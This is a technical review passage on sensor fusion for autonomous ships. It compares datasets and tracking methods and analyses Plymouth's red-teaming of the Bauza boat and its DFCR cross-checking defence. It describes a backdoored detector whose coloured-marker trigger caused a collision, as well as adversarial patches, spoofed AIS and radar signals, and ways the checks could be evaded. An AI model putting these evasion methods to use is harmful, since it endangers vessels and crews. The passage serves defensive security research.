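The voting example assumed detectors that miss 10% of objects and err independently of each other. Measurements on real water fit those assumptions less neatly. The most detailed come from three sets of recordings from China, none of which includes an attack. *WaterScenes* (Yao, Guan and colleagues, 2023) uses data from a small uncrewed boat that travelled through the waterways of Suzhou. *Surface Vessels Detection and Tracking Method and Datasets with Multi-Source Data Fusion* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of river traffic taken from the bank of the Yangtze. *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses data collected on a ship under way off Zhoushan.

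| | Suzhou | Yangtze | Zhoushan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Camera, 4D radar | Camera, marine radar, AIS | Camera, marine radar, AIS |
| Platform | Small boat | Fixed, 20 m above the river | Ship, camera at 12.5 m |
| Waters | Rivers, lakes, canals, moats | Busy river | Open water, narrow channels, port and anchorage |
| Amount | 54,120 images with radar data, about 7.5 hours at two a second | 22 scenes, 6 hours 20 minutes | 135 minutes |
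| Test data | A tenth of the images | 5 scenes, 36 minutes | 1,783 labelled images |
| Conditions | Sun, cloud, rain, snow, dusk, night | Sun, cloud, rain, fog | Normal visibility only |

### Marine radar and car radar

The Suzhou boat carried a 4D radar, a type that car makers use. The four dimensions are each reflecting point's distance, bearing, elevation angle and speed towards or away from the boat. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a review of perception in fog, rain and darkness, compares this type of radar with the two bands of marine radar.

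| | Marine, S-band | Marine, X-band | 4D millimetre-wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 2–4 GHz | 8–12 GHz | 77 GHz on the Suzhou boat |
| Distance resolution | 10–30 m | 1–15 m | 0.1–2 m |
| Bearing resolution | 1–2.3° | 0.5–1° | 1–3° |
| Range | Long | Long | Short, 200 m on the Suzhou boat |
| Strength | Long range in bad weather | Small targets | Fine detail close by |

The car radar also refreshes 15 times a second, compared with once every two seconds for the marine radar on the Yangtze. But a vessel travelling at 10 knots covers 200 metres in less than 40 seconds. That is enough warning for a small boat to steer round a pier, but far too little for a cargo ship. Liu and colleagues argue in *NavEYE* that the two kinds of radar differ so much that fusion methods from cars are hard to transfer directly to ships. The Suzhou results therefore apply mainly to small craft at close range.

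### Matching an image, an echo and a message

Late fusion software has to work out which camera detection, radar echo and AIS report belong to the same ship before it can combine them.

Fusion starts by aligning the sensors' readings in time. On the Yangtze, Huang and colleagues' camera delivered 25 images a second, while AIS messages arrived ten seconds to several minutes apart. They use the radar's two-second cycle as the common clock. They match each radar picture with the camera image closest in time, and move each AIS position forward along its reported course at its reported speed. For a ship at 12 knots, a ten-second-old report needs a correction of about 60 metres. The correction is wrong if the ship has turned since the report.

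The next step is to express everything in comparable coordinates. Radar and AIS positions give a bearing and distance from the vessel. For the camera, NavEYE converts the horizontal position of a ship in the image into a bearing:

bearing = arctan(Δu / f), with f = W / (2 tan(F/2)),

where Δu is the ship's offset from the centre of the image in pixels, W the width of the image and F the camera's angle of view. With 1,920 pixels and a view of 62.8 degrees, f is about 1,570 pixels, so a ship 400 pixels to the right of centre lies about 14 degrees to starboard.

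Distance is harder to estimate. NavEYE uses the height of the ship's lower edge in the image, which is similar to the waterline angle described earlier. That height differs by only about 8 pixels between ships at 1 and 4 nautical miles, while one degree of pitch shifts the whole image by nearly 30 pixels. Liu and colleagues report in their review that pitching and long-term vibration weaken methods that rely on a fixed calibration, and they describe newer methods that re-estimate the alignment as they run. *Multi-Modal Perception and Fusion for Maritime Autonomy* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2025), a survey that had not been peer reviewed, still lists misaligned sensors and asynchronous data among the field's limitations.

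The software then scores the possible pairs. NavEYE compares the latitude, longitude, speed and course of an AIS report and a radar echo using a version of the consistency check described earlier, but with a very loose limit. With the paper's settings, an AIS position can be about 1.7 kilometres north or south of an echo and still pass if the other values agree. The limit only has to exclude absurd pairs, so it offers little protection against a false position.

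When several pairs remain possible, the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing two lists, picks the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total mismatch. Suppose camera detection A has a mismatch of 0.2 with echo 1 and 0.3 with echo 2, and detection B has 0.3 with echo 1 and 0.9 with echo 2. Taking the best pair first joins A to 1 and leaves B with 2, for a total of 1.1. The Hungarian algorithm joins A to 2 and B to 1, for a total of 0.6. In the port and anchorage off Zhoushan, switching from best-pair-first matching to the Hungarian algorithm raised the share of correct matches from 61% to 80%.

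Some contacts detected by one sensor have no match in another. Huang and colleagues first match AIS to radar and radar to camera, because those pairs align best, and then try to match the leftover AIS reports to the leftover camera detections. In one scene, the radar echoes of three moored ships merged with that of the river bank. The software matched the camera detections of two ships directly to their AIS reports. The third ship had its AIS off, so it remained on the display as a camera-only contact.

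If the radar stops detecting a ship that another sensor is still following, MSTrack, the tracking method of Huang and colleagues, treats this as a missed detection. The method then predicts where the echo should be and searches that area again, starting from the ship's AIS position. If there is no AIS position in the area, it treats any remaining echo there as clutter. When the camera loses a ship, MSTrack extrapolates the ship's earlier movement across the image and keeps the extrapolated position if it agrees with the radar.

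Tests don't always include these cases. *Asynchronous Trajectory Matching-Based Multimodal Maritime Data Fusion for Vessel Traffic Surveillance* (2023) matched AIS to video from river banks and a bridge, but all 28 vessels in ten of its clips had AIS, so those clips cannot show how well the method works for a ship without it.

### Darkness, bad weather and small objects

Yao and colleagues measured detection by mean average precision, on which a perfect detector would score 100%. A detection counts as correct if it names the right class and the area it shares with the true outline is at least half the area the two cover together. The score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real objects found, averaged over seven classes, from piers to kayaks.

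The table gives the results for YOLOv8-M, a standard image detector, alone and with three successive frames of radar data.

| Test images | Camera alone | Camera and radar | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 84.4% | 88.8% | 4.4 points |
| Poor light | 74.8% | 82.1% | 7.3 points |
| Bad weather | 79.5% | 84.2% | 4.7 points |

Radar helped most in poor light, but the fused system still scored lower there than the camera alone did across all conditions. In one example with water drops on the lens, the fused version of another detector found sailors that the camera-only version had missed, but with low confidence, and it still missed one sailor.

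The overall gain also depends heavily on kayaks. The detection score for kayaks rose from 62.5% to 79.5%, which accounts for more than half of the improvement because all classes count equally. Without kayaks, the average gain is about 2.5 points. The whole dataset contains only 374 kayaks, so the test images probably include a few dozen. A second detector, YOLOX-M, already scored 76.1% on kayaks with the camera alone, and radar improved its overall score by only 2.3 points.

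A weak camera model can make fusion look better than it is. In the NavEYE tests, training a small general-purpose detector on ship images raised its score on the same measure from 58% to 91%, and a version that worked on full-resolution images reached 94%. That is a much larger gain than adding radar gave in Suzhou, and it needed no second sensor. The waters and the classes differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a designer should probably improve the camera model before attributing a gain to fusion.

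### Keeping track of ships

Fusion helped more with tracking, or following each ship over time without losing it or confusing it with another. Huang and colleagues scored trackers as 1 minus the number of errors (misses, false detections and changes of identity) per appearance of a real ship. MSTrack averaged 0.872 on the radar pictures. The improvements they report imply scores of about 0.70 for the simplest radar-only tracker and 0.73 for the best one. Compared with the best radar-only tracker, MSTrack cut errors from about 27 to 13 per 100 ship appearances.

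On camera images, MSTrack averaged 0.938. It tracked 92% of ship appearances under the right identity, compared with about 73% for DeepSORT, a camera-only tracker. One distant ship measured only about 60 by 35 pixels. MSTrack tracked it throughout, while all three camera-only trackers lost it or changed its identity within 600 images.

All the trackers started from the same detections, so the difference comes from how MSTrack uses the other sensors. Huang and colleagues also reserved whole scenes for testing, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and a model could otherwise score well on images that nearly matched its training data. The sample is small, though, with only 33 ships passing the camera in the five test scenes. The one foggy scene lasted seven minutes and included six of them. The platform also stood on land, so the tests did not include the pitching that upsets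 alignment on a ship.

*USVTrack* (2025), a later dataset from inland waterways, shows a similar result for car-type radar. Matching radar data to camera detections reduced the number of identity changes among tracked objects.

### When the fused estimate is worse than one sensor

Liu and colleagues measured position errors by putting a GPS logger on a 62-metre ferry off Zhoushan and comparing its track with what the NavEYE ship's radar and AIS receiver reported. The table gives root-mean-square errors, which weight large errors more heavily. The units are presumably metres for position and knots for speed.

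| Method | Position | Speed | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar alone | 215 | 2.48 | 14.4° |
| AIS alone | 87 | 0.83 | 34.1° |
| Average with fixed weights | 100 | 1.25 | 19.3° |
| Extended Kalman filter | 76 | 0.89 | 23.9° |
| NavEYE, weights vary with distance | 70 | 0.75 | 12.6° |

A plain average with fixed weights gave a worse position than AIS alone. This follows from the arithmetic of averages. If radar has weight w and the two errors are independent and unbiased, the variance of the fused position is

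w²σ_R² + (1 − w)²σ_A²,

where σ_R and σ_A are the errors of radar and AIS. With 215 and 87 metres, the best weight for radar is about 14%, which gives an error of 81 metres. Above 28%, the fused position is worse than the AIS position, and equal weights give 116 metres. The Kalman filter improved the position but not the speed, and its course was less accurate than the radar's.

NavEYE's own method did best on all three measures, with a position error 20% below that of AIS alone. It gives radar less weight as distance grows, because the radar beam spreads and locates ships less precisely. However, the published constants would give radar at most about 0.012% of the weight at any distance, making the fused track practically identical to the AIS track, which does not fit the results. The paper may contain a misprint, or the software may differ from the formula, so the 20% figure needs independent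 confirmation.

Losing a source can also cause errors. When the researchers simulated a loss of AIS and switched straight to radar, the ferry's estimated position jumped by 210 metres. Blending the radar position with a prediction from the earlier fused track, and phasing out the prediction over several seconds, cut the jump to 23 metres. The smoother track is easier for an autopilot to use, but during those seconds it still partly depends on AIS data from before the loss.

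A wrong match does more harm than a poor weight, because it attaches one ship's name, speed and course to another. About one in six of the AIS and radar pairs that NavEYE accepted were wrong. For camera detections, the share that it matched correctly depended on the traffic:

| Matching method | Open water | Narrow channel | Port and anchorage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing only | 76% | 13% | 18% |
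| Bearing and distance | 97% | 75% | 80% |

In open water, ships are far enough apart that bearing is mostly enough to tell them apart. In a channel they line up behind one another, and even the better method failed on a quarter of the ships. Liu and colleagues chose the settings separately for each type of water and used all the labelled images for testing, so performance on an unfamiliar coast may be lower.

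### Finding an object and naming it

Most of these gains are in detecting and locating objects. Radar helps much less with identifying them. Yao and colleagues trained models to classify radar points without the camera, and the best one labelled 89.7% of the points correctly. It scored 55.7% on a stricter measure that counts every class equally and penalises both missed and wrongly added points. A model can do well on the first measure by labelling the large, common objects correctly. On average, ships returned about 80 points each, kayaks about seven and sailors fewer than five.

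Radar gives some clues to an object's type. Metal buoys reflected more strongly than plastic kayaks, and piers stayed still. Such clues may separate a buoy from a boat, but they hardly distinguish one type of large ship from another. In Suzhou, adding radar raised the camera's score only from 93.7% to 94.1% for the class "ship" and from 95.8% to 96.3% for "vessel". When only a single frame of radar data was added, the score for "vessel" fell to 95.0%.

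The Yangtze study does not test whether fusion names objects correctly, because Huang and colleagues labelled everything "vessel". They used one label because radar images rarely reveal a vessel's type and AIS already supplies it. If a camera model mistakes a warship for a person, as in Tam's example, radar can show that the object is far too large or fast to be a person, but it cannot supply the right name.

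### Chance errors and chosen ones

All the scores above are averages over ordinary traffic, so they do not measure security. Unlike rain or darkness, an attacker can choose which sensor to corrupt and by how much, and can time the attack for when a mistake would do the most damage. Measuring security requires running the same system with and without an attack, as the Plymouth team did with DFCR.

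Reducing ordinary errors can make deception easier. In the ferry example, the most accurate fixed average gives AIS 86% of the weight. A false AIS position 500 metres away would then move the fused position by about 430 metres, compared with 250 metres under equal weights. Ivanov and colleagues' advice to protect the most precise sensor first applies here, but that sensor is AIS, which the receiving vessel gets by radio from someone else.

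If the ferry's measured errors are typical and split evenly between the two axes, the consistency check would be much looser than in the earlier example, with a 99% threshold of about 500 metres instead of 96. Better time alignment could lower the threshold, since some of the error may come from old AIS reports rather than from noise.

MSTrack shows another drawback. It performs well partly because it uses data from one sensor to interpret data from another. It uses AIS positions to judge whether a faint echo is a ship, and radar to judge whether to continue a camera track. This makes agreement between the sensors weaker evidence that both are right. To expose a false report with the same sensors, a designer would have to keep a copy of what each one detected on its own.

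A second sensor should matter most in fog, but there is little data on those conditions. According to the review by Liu and colleagues, most public maritime datasets were recorded in clear weather and rely on ordinary cameras. Of the 19 it lists, five include radar and none includes AIS.

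## A security trial of fusion on an uncrewed vessel

Mathew Walter, Aaron Barrett and Kimberly Tam of the University of Plymouth fed false contacts to the same ship detectors with and without DFCR, their cross-checking method. In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025), they report that DFCR cut a measure of error by up to 35% when they altered the images that the detectors read, and by up to 100% when they used adversarial patches or false signals. The 100% figures come from attacks in which the false contact appeared on only one sensor.

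### Attacks on a vessel with one camera

DFCR followed two years of work on how to attack such vessels. In April 2023 a Plymouth team published a set of attacks it had tested on working autonomous vessels. Several succeeded, but their effects at sea differed from those in laboratory studies, where light and background hardly change.

The group then wrote RedAI, a checklist for red teaming, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) describes a version in which the testers first agree the scope with the system's owner and gather information about the software. They then try attacks under realistic conditions, judge which ones a real attacker would probably use, and recommend defences. The owner should have the system retested as new attacks appear. Walter and colleagues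 published a journal version of the paper in September 2024.

The test case was Bauza, an uncrewed boat that people control from a remote operations centre over a satellite link. When the link failed, a program on board took over and used a single camera to detect obstacles. Bauza continued its mission unless the program detected an object, in which case it stopped and waited for the link to return. A ghost contact could therefore delay the boat.

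In the worst result, the test craft ran into a vessel that its camera model had failed to recognise. The researchers had poisoned the training data so that the model worked normally until a certain coloured marker came into view, then stopped recognising the vessel that displayed it. For the riskier tests, they used a smaller boat with the same software and kept the throttle under manual control. The position of the sun affected how well the attack worked, and salt and water droplets on the camera housing weakened both the attack and ordinary detection.

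Walter and colleagues considered an adversarial patch one of the most likely attacks, because the attacker needs no access to the boat or its model. In one image, a digitally added patch hid a vessel that the model had detected with a confidence of 0.57. Small changes to many pixels also worked, lowering the model's confidence in its detection of another boat from 0.82 to below 0.3, the threshold under which the software ignores a detection. Walter and colleagues thought this second attack less practical, because the attacker would have to alter the camera feed as it arrived, and anyone with that much access could probably take over the boat's control computer by simpler means.

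Bauza's camera software had no defence against any of these attacks. The researchers advised combining several sensors, among other measures, but warned that an attacker might disable all but one and leave the software relying on it.

### The boat and its recordings

Bauza is a C-Enduro, a small survey craft. According to Scott's *C-Enduro USV delivered for military data gathering trials*, the C-Enduro that the Royal Navy received is 4.8 metres long and reaches 6.5 knots. That vessel carries ten scientific and survey sensors and has a satellite positioning system accurate to centimetres. None of the DFCR experiments interfered with satellite positioning, so they do not show how the method would perform if Bauza's own position were wrong.

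The researchers recorded data on several days between 2022 and 2024 in a test area off Cawsand, in Plymouth Sound. They saved the boat's screen displays, including the radar picture, the electronic chart with its AIS symbols, and a high-resolution camera view, and labelled them all by hand. They also demonstrated attacks and defences at sea, but all their published scores come from the recorded scenes.

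The DFCR results apply to the University of Plymouth's research software, not to the commercial navigation system that was later due to replace it on Bauza. The university's *Marine autonomy USV Bauza* describes a refit with the commercial system, which has its own radar and collision-avoidance functions. Marine Technology News' *Robosys Wins Contract For USV Integrated Maritime Autonomy Solution* (2025) reported the contract that August.

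### Three detectors and three checks

DFCR is a form of late fusion. The software first puts the radar picture, the AIS display and the camera view into a single image. Three detectors then search it, one for radar echoes, one for AIS symbols and one for objects in the camera view. The researchers made all three by further training YOLOv8 nano, the smallest version of YOLOv8, on maritime images. For each contact, a detector returns a class, a box around the object and a confidence between 0 and 1.

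DFCR then applies three checks to every contact. The first, multisensor validation, looks for a counterpart on the other sensors. For example, an AIS report of a ship within radar range should have a radar echo. The contact passes if its box and class match those from the other detectors well enough.

The second check, position validation, compares where the sensors place the contact. To compare a radar echo with the camera view, the software has to predict where in the image the echo should appear. It does this with a homography, a formula that maps points on one flat surface to points on another. In this case the first surface is the radar display, which represents the sea from above, and the second is the camera image. A point (x, y) on the radar display maps to the image point

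x′ = (h₁₁x + h₁₂y + h₁₃) / (h₃₁x + h₃₂y + h₃₃),

y′ = (h₂₁x + h₂₂y + h₂₃) / (h₃₁x + h₃₂y + h₃₃),

where the nine values of h describe how the camera views the water. The division makes equal distances on the sea look smaller towards the horizon. As with NavEYE, pitching upsets the alignment. The researchers allow for errors by treating each predicted position as the centre of a normal distribution and accepting camera contacts that lie near enough to it. This creates the same kind of blind zone as any other consistency check.

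The third check, metadata validation, deals with attacks on two sensors at once. When Walter and colleagues applied RedAI to a basic fused system, they could deceive it by pairing a false AIS message with a real floating object. For example, an attacker could broadcast an AIS message for a tanker at the position of a buoy. The radar and camera would both detect an object at that position, but the message would describe a ship perhaps 250 metres long, while the buoy is a few metres across.

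To catch this, the software compares the length and width in the AIS message with the size of the radar echo. It labels the pair as plausible or anomalous using a support vector machine, a simple classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples. The classifier calculates w · D + b, where D holds the measured features, w holds their learned weights, and b is a constant. A positive result means plausible and a negative one means anomalous.

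Size is harder to judge at long range because the radar beam spreads. At 4 nautical miles, a beam one degree wide is about 130 metres across, so an echo on the screen looks at least roughly that wide. A distant buoy can therefore look as wide as a ship, although its echo is usually weaker. The paper does not report the classifier's accuracy at different ranges.

### Working out a score

Each check changes the contact's confidence by a fixed amount, which DFCR adds if the contact passes and subtracts if it fails. For check k, the rule is

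new confidence = old confidence + δₖ × sₖ,

where δₖ is the amount and sₖ is +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. Confidence cannot go below 0 or above 1, so the software sets any result outside that range to the nearer limit.

The developer chooses the amounts. Walter and colleagues give an increase of 0.3 as an example but do not list the values they used in the experiments. The table uses an assumed value of 0.3 for every check and invented starting scores. A contact with no counterpart counts as failing all three checks.

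| AIS contact | Start | After multisensor check | After position check | After metadata check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tanker, seen by radar and camera | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| False tanker on open water | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| False tanker at the position of a buoy | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The false tanker on open water ends with a score of zero. The one at the buoy fails the metadata check but still ends at 0.70, above the detection threshold of 0.3. With these values, the failure shows that something is wrong but does not remove the contact. A larger amount for the metadata check would lower the score further, but the formula uses the same amount for a pass as for a failure, so contacts that pass would also gain more.

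The paper gives two versions of the calculation, which can produce different results. The step-by-step algorithm applies the limits of 0 and 1 after every check, as in the table. The closing formula adds all three changes first and applies the limits once. For the false tanker at the buoy, the formula gives 0.80 + 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.30 = 1.10, which the software reduces to 1.00. The failed metadata check has no effect on the final score because the first two checks raise the total to 1.40, which is still above 1 after the 0.30 deduction.

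Because the limits are applied at every step, the order of the checks affects the final score. If the metadata check came first, the same contact would go from 0.80 to 0.50, then to 0.80 and then to 1.00. In the published order the metadata check comes last, so no later increase can cancel its penalty. A developer who follows the closing formula or rearranges the checks would lose that protection.

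### Results without an attack

The researchers measured performance by loss, the difference between a contact's confidence and its true value, which is 1 for a real object and 0 for a false one. Mean squared loss averages the squares of these differences, so large errors count for more. The table gives mean squared loss for all four experiments, along with average confidence, which is derived from the paper's average losses. Higher confidence is better in the first row, where all contacts were real, and worse in the other rows, where all were false.

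| Test | Scenarios | Squared loss, detectors alone | Squared loss, DFCR | Reduction | Average confidence, detectors alone | Average confidence, DFCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 300 | 0.171 | 0.121 | 29% | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Altered image | 100 | 0.499 | 0.323 | 35% | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Camera patch | Not stated | 0.254 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| One false signal | 100 | 0.513 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.71 | 0.00 |
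| Three false signals | 100 | 0.645 | 0.514 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Five false signals | 100 | 0.622 | 0.444 | 29% | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Without an attack, DFCR raised the average confidence in real contacts from 0.62 to 0.75. This is limited evidence for DFCR, because every contact in the test was real and anything that raised scores would have helped. Adding 0.13 to each detector's score would have reduced the squared loss to 0.09 or less, which is lower than DFCR's loss. A test that included wave clutter and other ordinary false alarms would have shown whether DFCR can distinguish them from real objects.

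The scores also became more uneven. The standard deviation of the losses rose from 0.17 to 0.24, and the gap between the smallest and largest losses rose from 0.62 to 0.77. A gap of 0.77 means that at least one real contact finished with a confidence of 0.23 or less. The detectors discarded anything below 0.3, so that contact probably started with a higher confidence, which the checks then reduced. The paper does not report how many real contacts were affected or what they were. A small boat without AIS would be an obvious candidate, since it has one fewer counterpart than a ship.

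### Results with false contacts

In the second experiment, the researchers altered pixels in the combined image so that the detectors reported contacts that did not exist. They used an automated search to look for changes that raised the confidence of the AIS and radar detectors together. DFCR lowered the average confidence in these ghost contacts from 0.69 to 0.54, which was still well above the detection threshold. It reduced the squared loss by 35%.

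JPEG compression, a much simpler defence, did better. It discards fine detail, including much of the added pattern. It lowered the squared loss to 0.195 and the average confidence to 0.33. Adding random noise to the image made almost no difference.

Walter and colleagues prefer DFCR to compression for several reasons. Compression can erase distant boats and buoys, which cover only a few pixels, and other researchers have designed altered images that survive it. Compression also has no effect on false AIS messages. They add that its results had about three times the spread of the other methods' results, but their figures show a smaller difference, with a standard deviation of 0.30 for compression, 0.19 for DFCR and 0.13 for the undefended detectors. The two defences work at different stages, and the researchers suggest combining DFCR with existing methods, but they did not test a combination.

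The third experiment attacked the camera alone. The attacker had full knowledge of the camera model and used it to generate patches that made the model report objects where there were none. Without a defence, these false objects had an average confidence of 0.50. DFCR reduced the confidence to zero in every case. The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples of the attack. They retrained the model with 197 patched images, about a tenth of the training data, but the squared loss only fell from 0.254 to 0.199. Retraining also made the model slightly less accurate on ordinary images.

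The paper does not give the number of scenarios in the patch experiment, but the sample was probably about as large as in the other attack tests. The reported p-value is what the significance test's usual approximation would give for 98 pairs of scores, with the DFCR score lower in every pair.

Walter and colleagues attribute much of this result to the lack of a matching AIS or radar contact. A patch on a camera image does not create a radar echo, so DFCR could reject the ghost without recognising the patch as an attack. The result should therefore extend to other kinds of camera patch that create a false object within radar range. It is the study's clearest evidence that a second sensor can help when an attack on the first succeeds.

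In the fourth experiment, the researchers added false AIS and radar signals to the recorded scenes, with 100 examples each for one, three and five false signals. They compared DFCR only with the undefended detectors because compression and adversarial training do not apply to this attack. DFCR always reduced the confidence of a single false signal to zero, but it cut the squared loss by only 20% with three signals and 29% with five. False contacts in the three-signal test kept an average confidence of 0.69, not far below the 0.75 that DFCR gave real contacts in the first experiment, so an operator could not reliably tell them apart by score.

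The researchers write that DFCR performs better as the number of false signals grows, because it has more information to compare. Their results show this improvement only between three false signals and five, and DFCR performed far worse with either number than with one.

The drop probably occurred because the false signals supported each other. A single false AIS contact has no false radar echo to match, but when a scene contains false signals of both kinds, some may lie close enough together to pass the multisensor and position checks. This would be like the voting example, where two captured detectors could outvote the third. The paper does not give separate scores for false signals that matched each other and those that did not, which would show whether this happened.

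These percentages measure changes in squared loss, not the share of attacks that DFCR stopped. If a ghost's confidence falls from 0.70 to 0.56, its squared loss falls by 36%, but the ghost remains on the screen. Working out how often an attack would have changed the vessel's course requires the number of ghosts that stayed above a threshold at which the vessel acts. The reductions to zero are easier to interpret, because a score of zero is below any threshold.

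### One image for three detectors

The altered-image experiment also shows that the design has a common cause of failure. The radar, AIS and camera signals reach the boat separately, but the software combines them into one image before the detectors examine it, so anyone who can change that image can alter all three readings at once.

The design also makes AIS more vulnerable than it needs to be. An AIS message gives the position in numbers, which software can read without image recognition. The Plymouth software instead displays the position as a symbol on a chart and uses a model trained to find the symbol. The altered-image attack worked on AIS because it could make that model detect a symbol that was not there. If the software took positions directly from the decoded messages, the attacker would have to forge a message instead. DFCR already uses decoded AIS data for the ship's size, so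 it could presumably do the same for the position.

The 35% reduction may therefore understate what the checks could achieve with separate data paths. It may also overstate the practical danger, because the attacker needs access to the boat's computer or display feed while the boat is operating. In the RedAI study, the same researchers considered attacks that need such access less likely than patches.

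In a related simplification, the researchers inserted the false signals into the recorded scenes or the boat's data instead of transmitting them by radio. The experiment therefore shows how DFCR handles a false contact once it is in the system, but not how hard it would be for an attacker at sea to produce one. Walter and colleagues assume that an attacker would find it very difficult to create a radar contact with the right characteristics, and much of DFCR's strength against false AIS messages depends on that assumption.

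### Hidden ships and informed attackers

All the attacks in the DFCR experiments added contacts, whereas the attack that caused a collision in the RedAI study made the camera miss a ship. DFCR has not been tested on missed contacts, although the researchers expect that cross-checking would help against patches that hide or disguise an object, and against poisoned models.

Whether it helps depends on how the developer sets the rules for missing counterparts. Suppose a small boat without AIS is close enough for both radar and camera to detect it, and its radar contact starts at 0.60. This example omits the metadata check, which needs an AIS message, and uses 0.3 for each of the other two. If the camera also detects the boat, the radar contact passes both checks and ends at 1.00. If a patch hides the boat from the camera model, the same radar contact fails both and ends at zero. The radar works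 correctly in both cases, but the attack on the camera removes the boat from both sensors' results.

A developer can avoid this by penalising a missing counterpart only when the other sensor should certainly have detected the object. Walter and colleagues describe the multisensor check roughly this way, giving the example of an AIS report of a position within radar range. However, their formula can return only a pass or a failure, with no neutral result for a check that does not apply. The experiments did not score real boats that only one sensor could detect, so they do not show how the software treats them.

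The attackers in the experiments also did not know about DFCR. In the altered-image test, the attacker used an automated search to maximise the detectors' original confidence. An adaptive attacker would try to maximise the score after the checks, which might require a weaker but better-matched set of false contacts. In the patch test, the attacker knew everything about the camera model but did not try to produce a matching radar contact.

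The metadata check works against a false tanker because a buoy's echo is too small for a tanker. An attacker who knew this could claim to be a small boat instead, which would fit the echo. The researchers reply that using an object of the right size makes the attack harder and brings the attacker little practical benefit. That is reasonable if the aim is to simulate a tanker. But in the RedAI study, the Bauza stopped for any object it detected during a loss of communications, so a false small boat would have delayed it just as effectively as a false tanker.

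The results are also limited because all the data came from one boat in one test area, and neighbouring screenshots from the same day can be almost identical. The paper's very small p-values show that the differences are unlikely to be due to chance within those recordings, but they do not establish that DFCR would perform as well in a crowded port or with a different radar, where the detectors might match the wrong contacts even without an attack.

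### Processing time and the operator's role

Average processing time rose from 0.098 to 0.278 seconds in a scenario of about eight minutes. The researchers ran unoptimised code on a computer with a recent Intel i9 processor and an Nvidia RTX 4070 graphics card. At 6.5 knots, a C-Enduro travels less than a metre in 0.278 seconds, so the delay hardly matters for a boat of this kind. It could matter on a small, less powerful onboard computer, or on an aircraft.

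The number of contacts could become a greater problem. Software may have to compare each contact on one sensor with each contact on another to find matches. Ten AIS contacts and ten radar contacts make 100 possible pairs, and 100 of each make 10,000. Walter and colleagues note that an attacker might flood the screen with contacts until the computer crashes. They excluded this attack from the study, along with others that aim to make the system unavailable.

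The researchers also stress that DFCR does not block anything. It displays the adjusted score next to each contact, and the remote operator decides what to do. They recommend that AI should at first assist human operators in high-risk work, not replace them. A real boat with a wrongly reduced score would still be on the screen for the operator to notice, which answers much of the concern about boats without a counterpart, provided that the operator has time to look at low-scoring contacts. The researchers also envisage a second program that uses the score to steer. This safeguard would not apply there, because the program needs a threshold below which it ignores a contact.

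The paper includes no trial with operators, so it does not show whether they would notice a low score, investigate it or learn to ignore it after several false warnings. The researchers acknowledge that more information on the screen could overwhelm an operator, but they did not try to find the best amount to show.

The operator also depends on the security of the centre ashore. In *Visualisation of cyber vulnerabilities in maritime human-autonomy teaming technology*, Walter, Vineetha Harish and colleagues (2025) carried out penetration tests (authorised break-in attempts) on real AI systems, remote operations centres and autonomous vessels. They argue that a security assessment has to include the conventional computers and networks as well as the AI.

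Walter, Barrett and Tam say they aim to make an attack on DFCR take so much time, money and skill that it is no longer worthwhile, and they do not claim that the system is immune. The experiments support part of this argument, because a false contact on a single sensor stopped working and an attacker would need to deceive a second one. But the researchers did not measure how much time, money or skill that would take. In the three-signal test, false contacts kept most of their confidence even though no one had tried to design them to get around the checks.

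## Tests of cross-checking on recorded and simulated voyages

A false contact that passes DFCR's checks in one scene may still become detectable a few minutes later, because its reported position has to keep agreeing with the radar while both vessels move. Several researchers have tested checks that use evidence gathered over time in this way. They replayed recordings of real voyages with part of the data altered, or simulated the whole voyage, so they knew when each attack began and which reports were false. Some tests check the type and position reported by another vessel, while others check the position reported by a vessel's own satellite receiver.

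### Comparing AIS with radar, scan by scan

Katsilieris, Braca and Coraluppi (2013), in *Detection of malicious AIS position spoofing by exploiting radar information*, treated a doubtful AIS track as a choice between two hypotheses. Under the null hypothesis the AIS data are trustworthy, and under the alternative they are false. Their method is a sequential likelihood ratio test, which adds up evidence from successive measurements and stops when it is strong enough either way. In simplified form, the test statistic after n comparisons is

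Sₙ = Σ log [p(xᵢ | false) / p(xᵢ | trustworthy)],

where xᵢ is the difference between the AIS and radar positions at comparison i, and p is the probability of a difference of that size under each hypothesis. The software raises an alarm if the sum rises above an upper limit, accepts the AIS data if it falls below a lower one, and otherwise waits for the next measurement.

With the errors from the earlier consistency check, a single check misses a 50-metre error in an AIS position 89% of the time. Suppose the sequential test raises an alarm once the observed differences are 10,000 times more probable with a 50-metre offset in a given direction than with no offset. If the offset is present, each scan multiplies this ratio by about 3.5 on average, so the alarm comes after about eight scans. If there is no offset, the ratio shrinks at the same rate and falls to one in a hundred after about four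 scans. A 20-metre offset takes nearly fifty scans to detect.

In practice, the offset is not known in advance. Katsilieris and colleagues therefore used a generalised version of the test, which uses the values that best fit the measurements, and compared it with the ideal test on real and simulated data. The generalised version needs a higher alarm threshold, because some offset always fits noisy data slightly better than no offset.

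Constant accidental errors, such as a wrongly entered antenna position, also add up from scan to scan and eventually trigger an alarm. The designer can prevent this by tolerating a constant offset, but an attacker can then exploit the same tolerance.

### What a missing echo implies

Sometimes the radar shows nothing at the position given in an AIS message. This is stronger evidence of a false contact when the radar was more likely to detect a real ship there. Suppose it detects such a ship in eight scans out of ten, the minimum in IMO's standard, and one AIS contact in a thousand is false. Each missing echo then multiplies the odds that the contact is false by five. Three in a row raise the probability from 0.1% to about 11%, and five raise it to about 76%.

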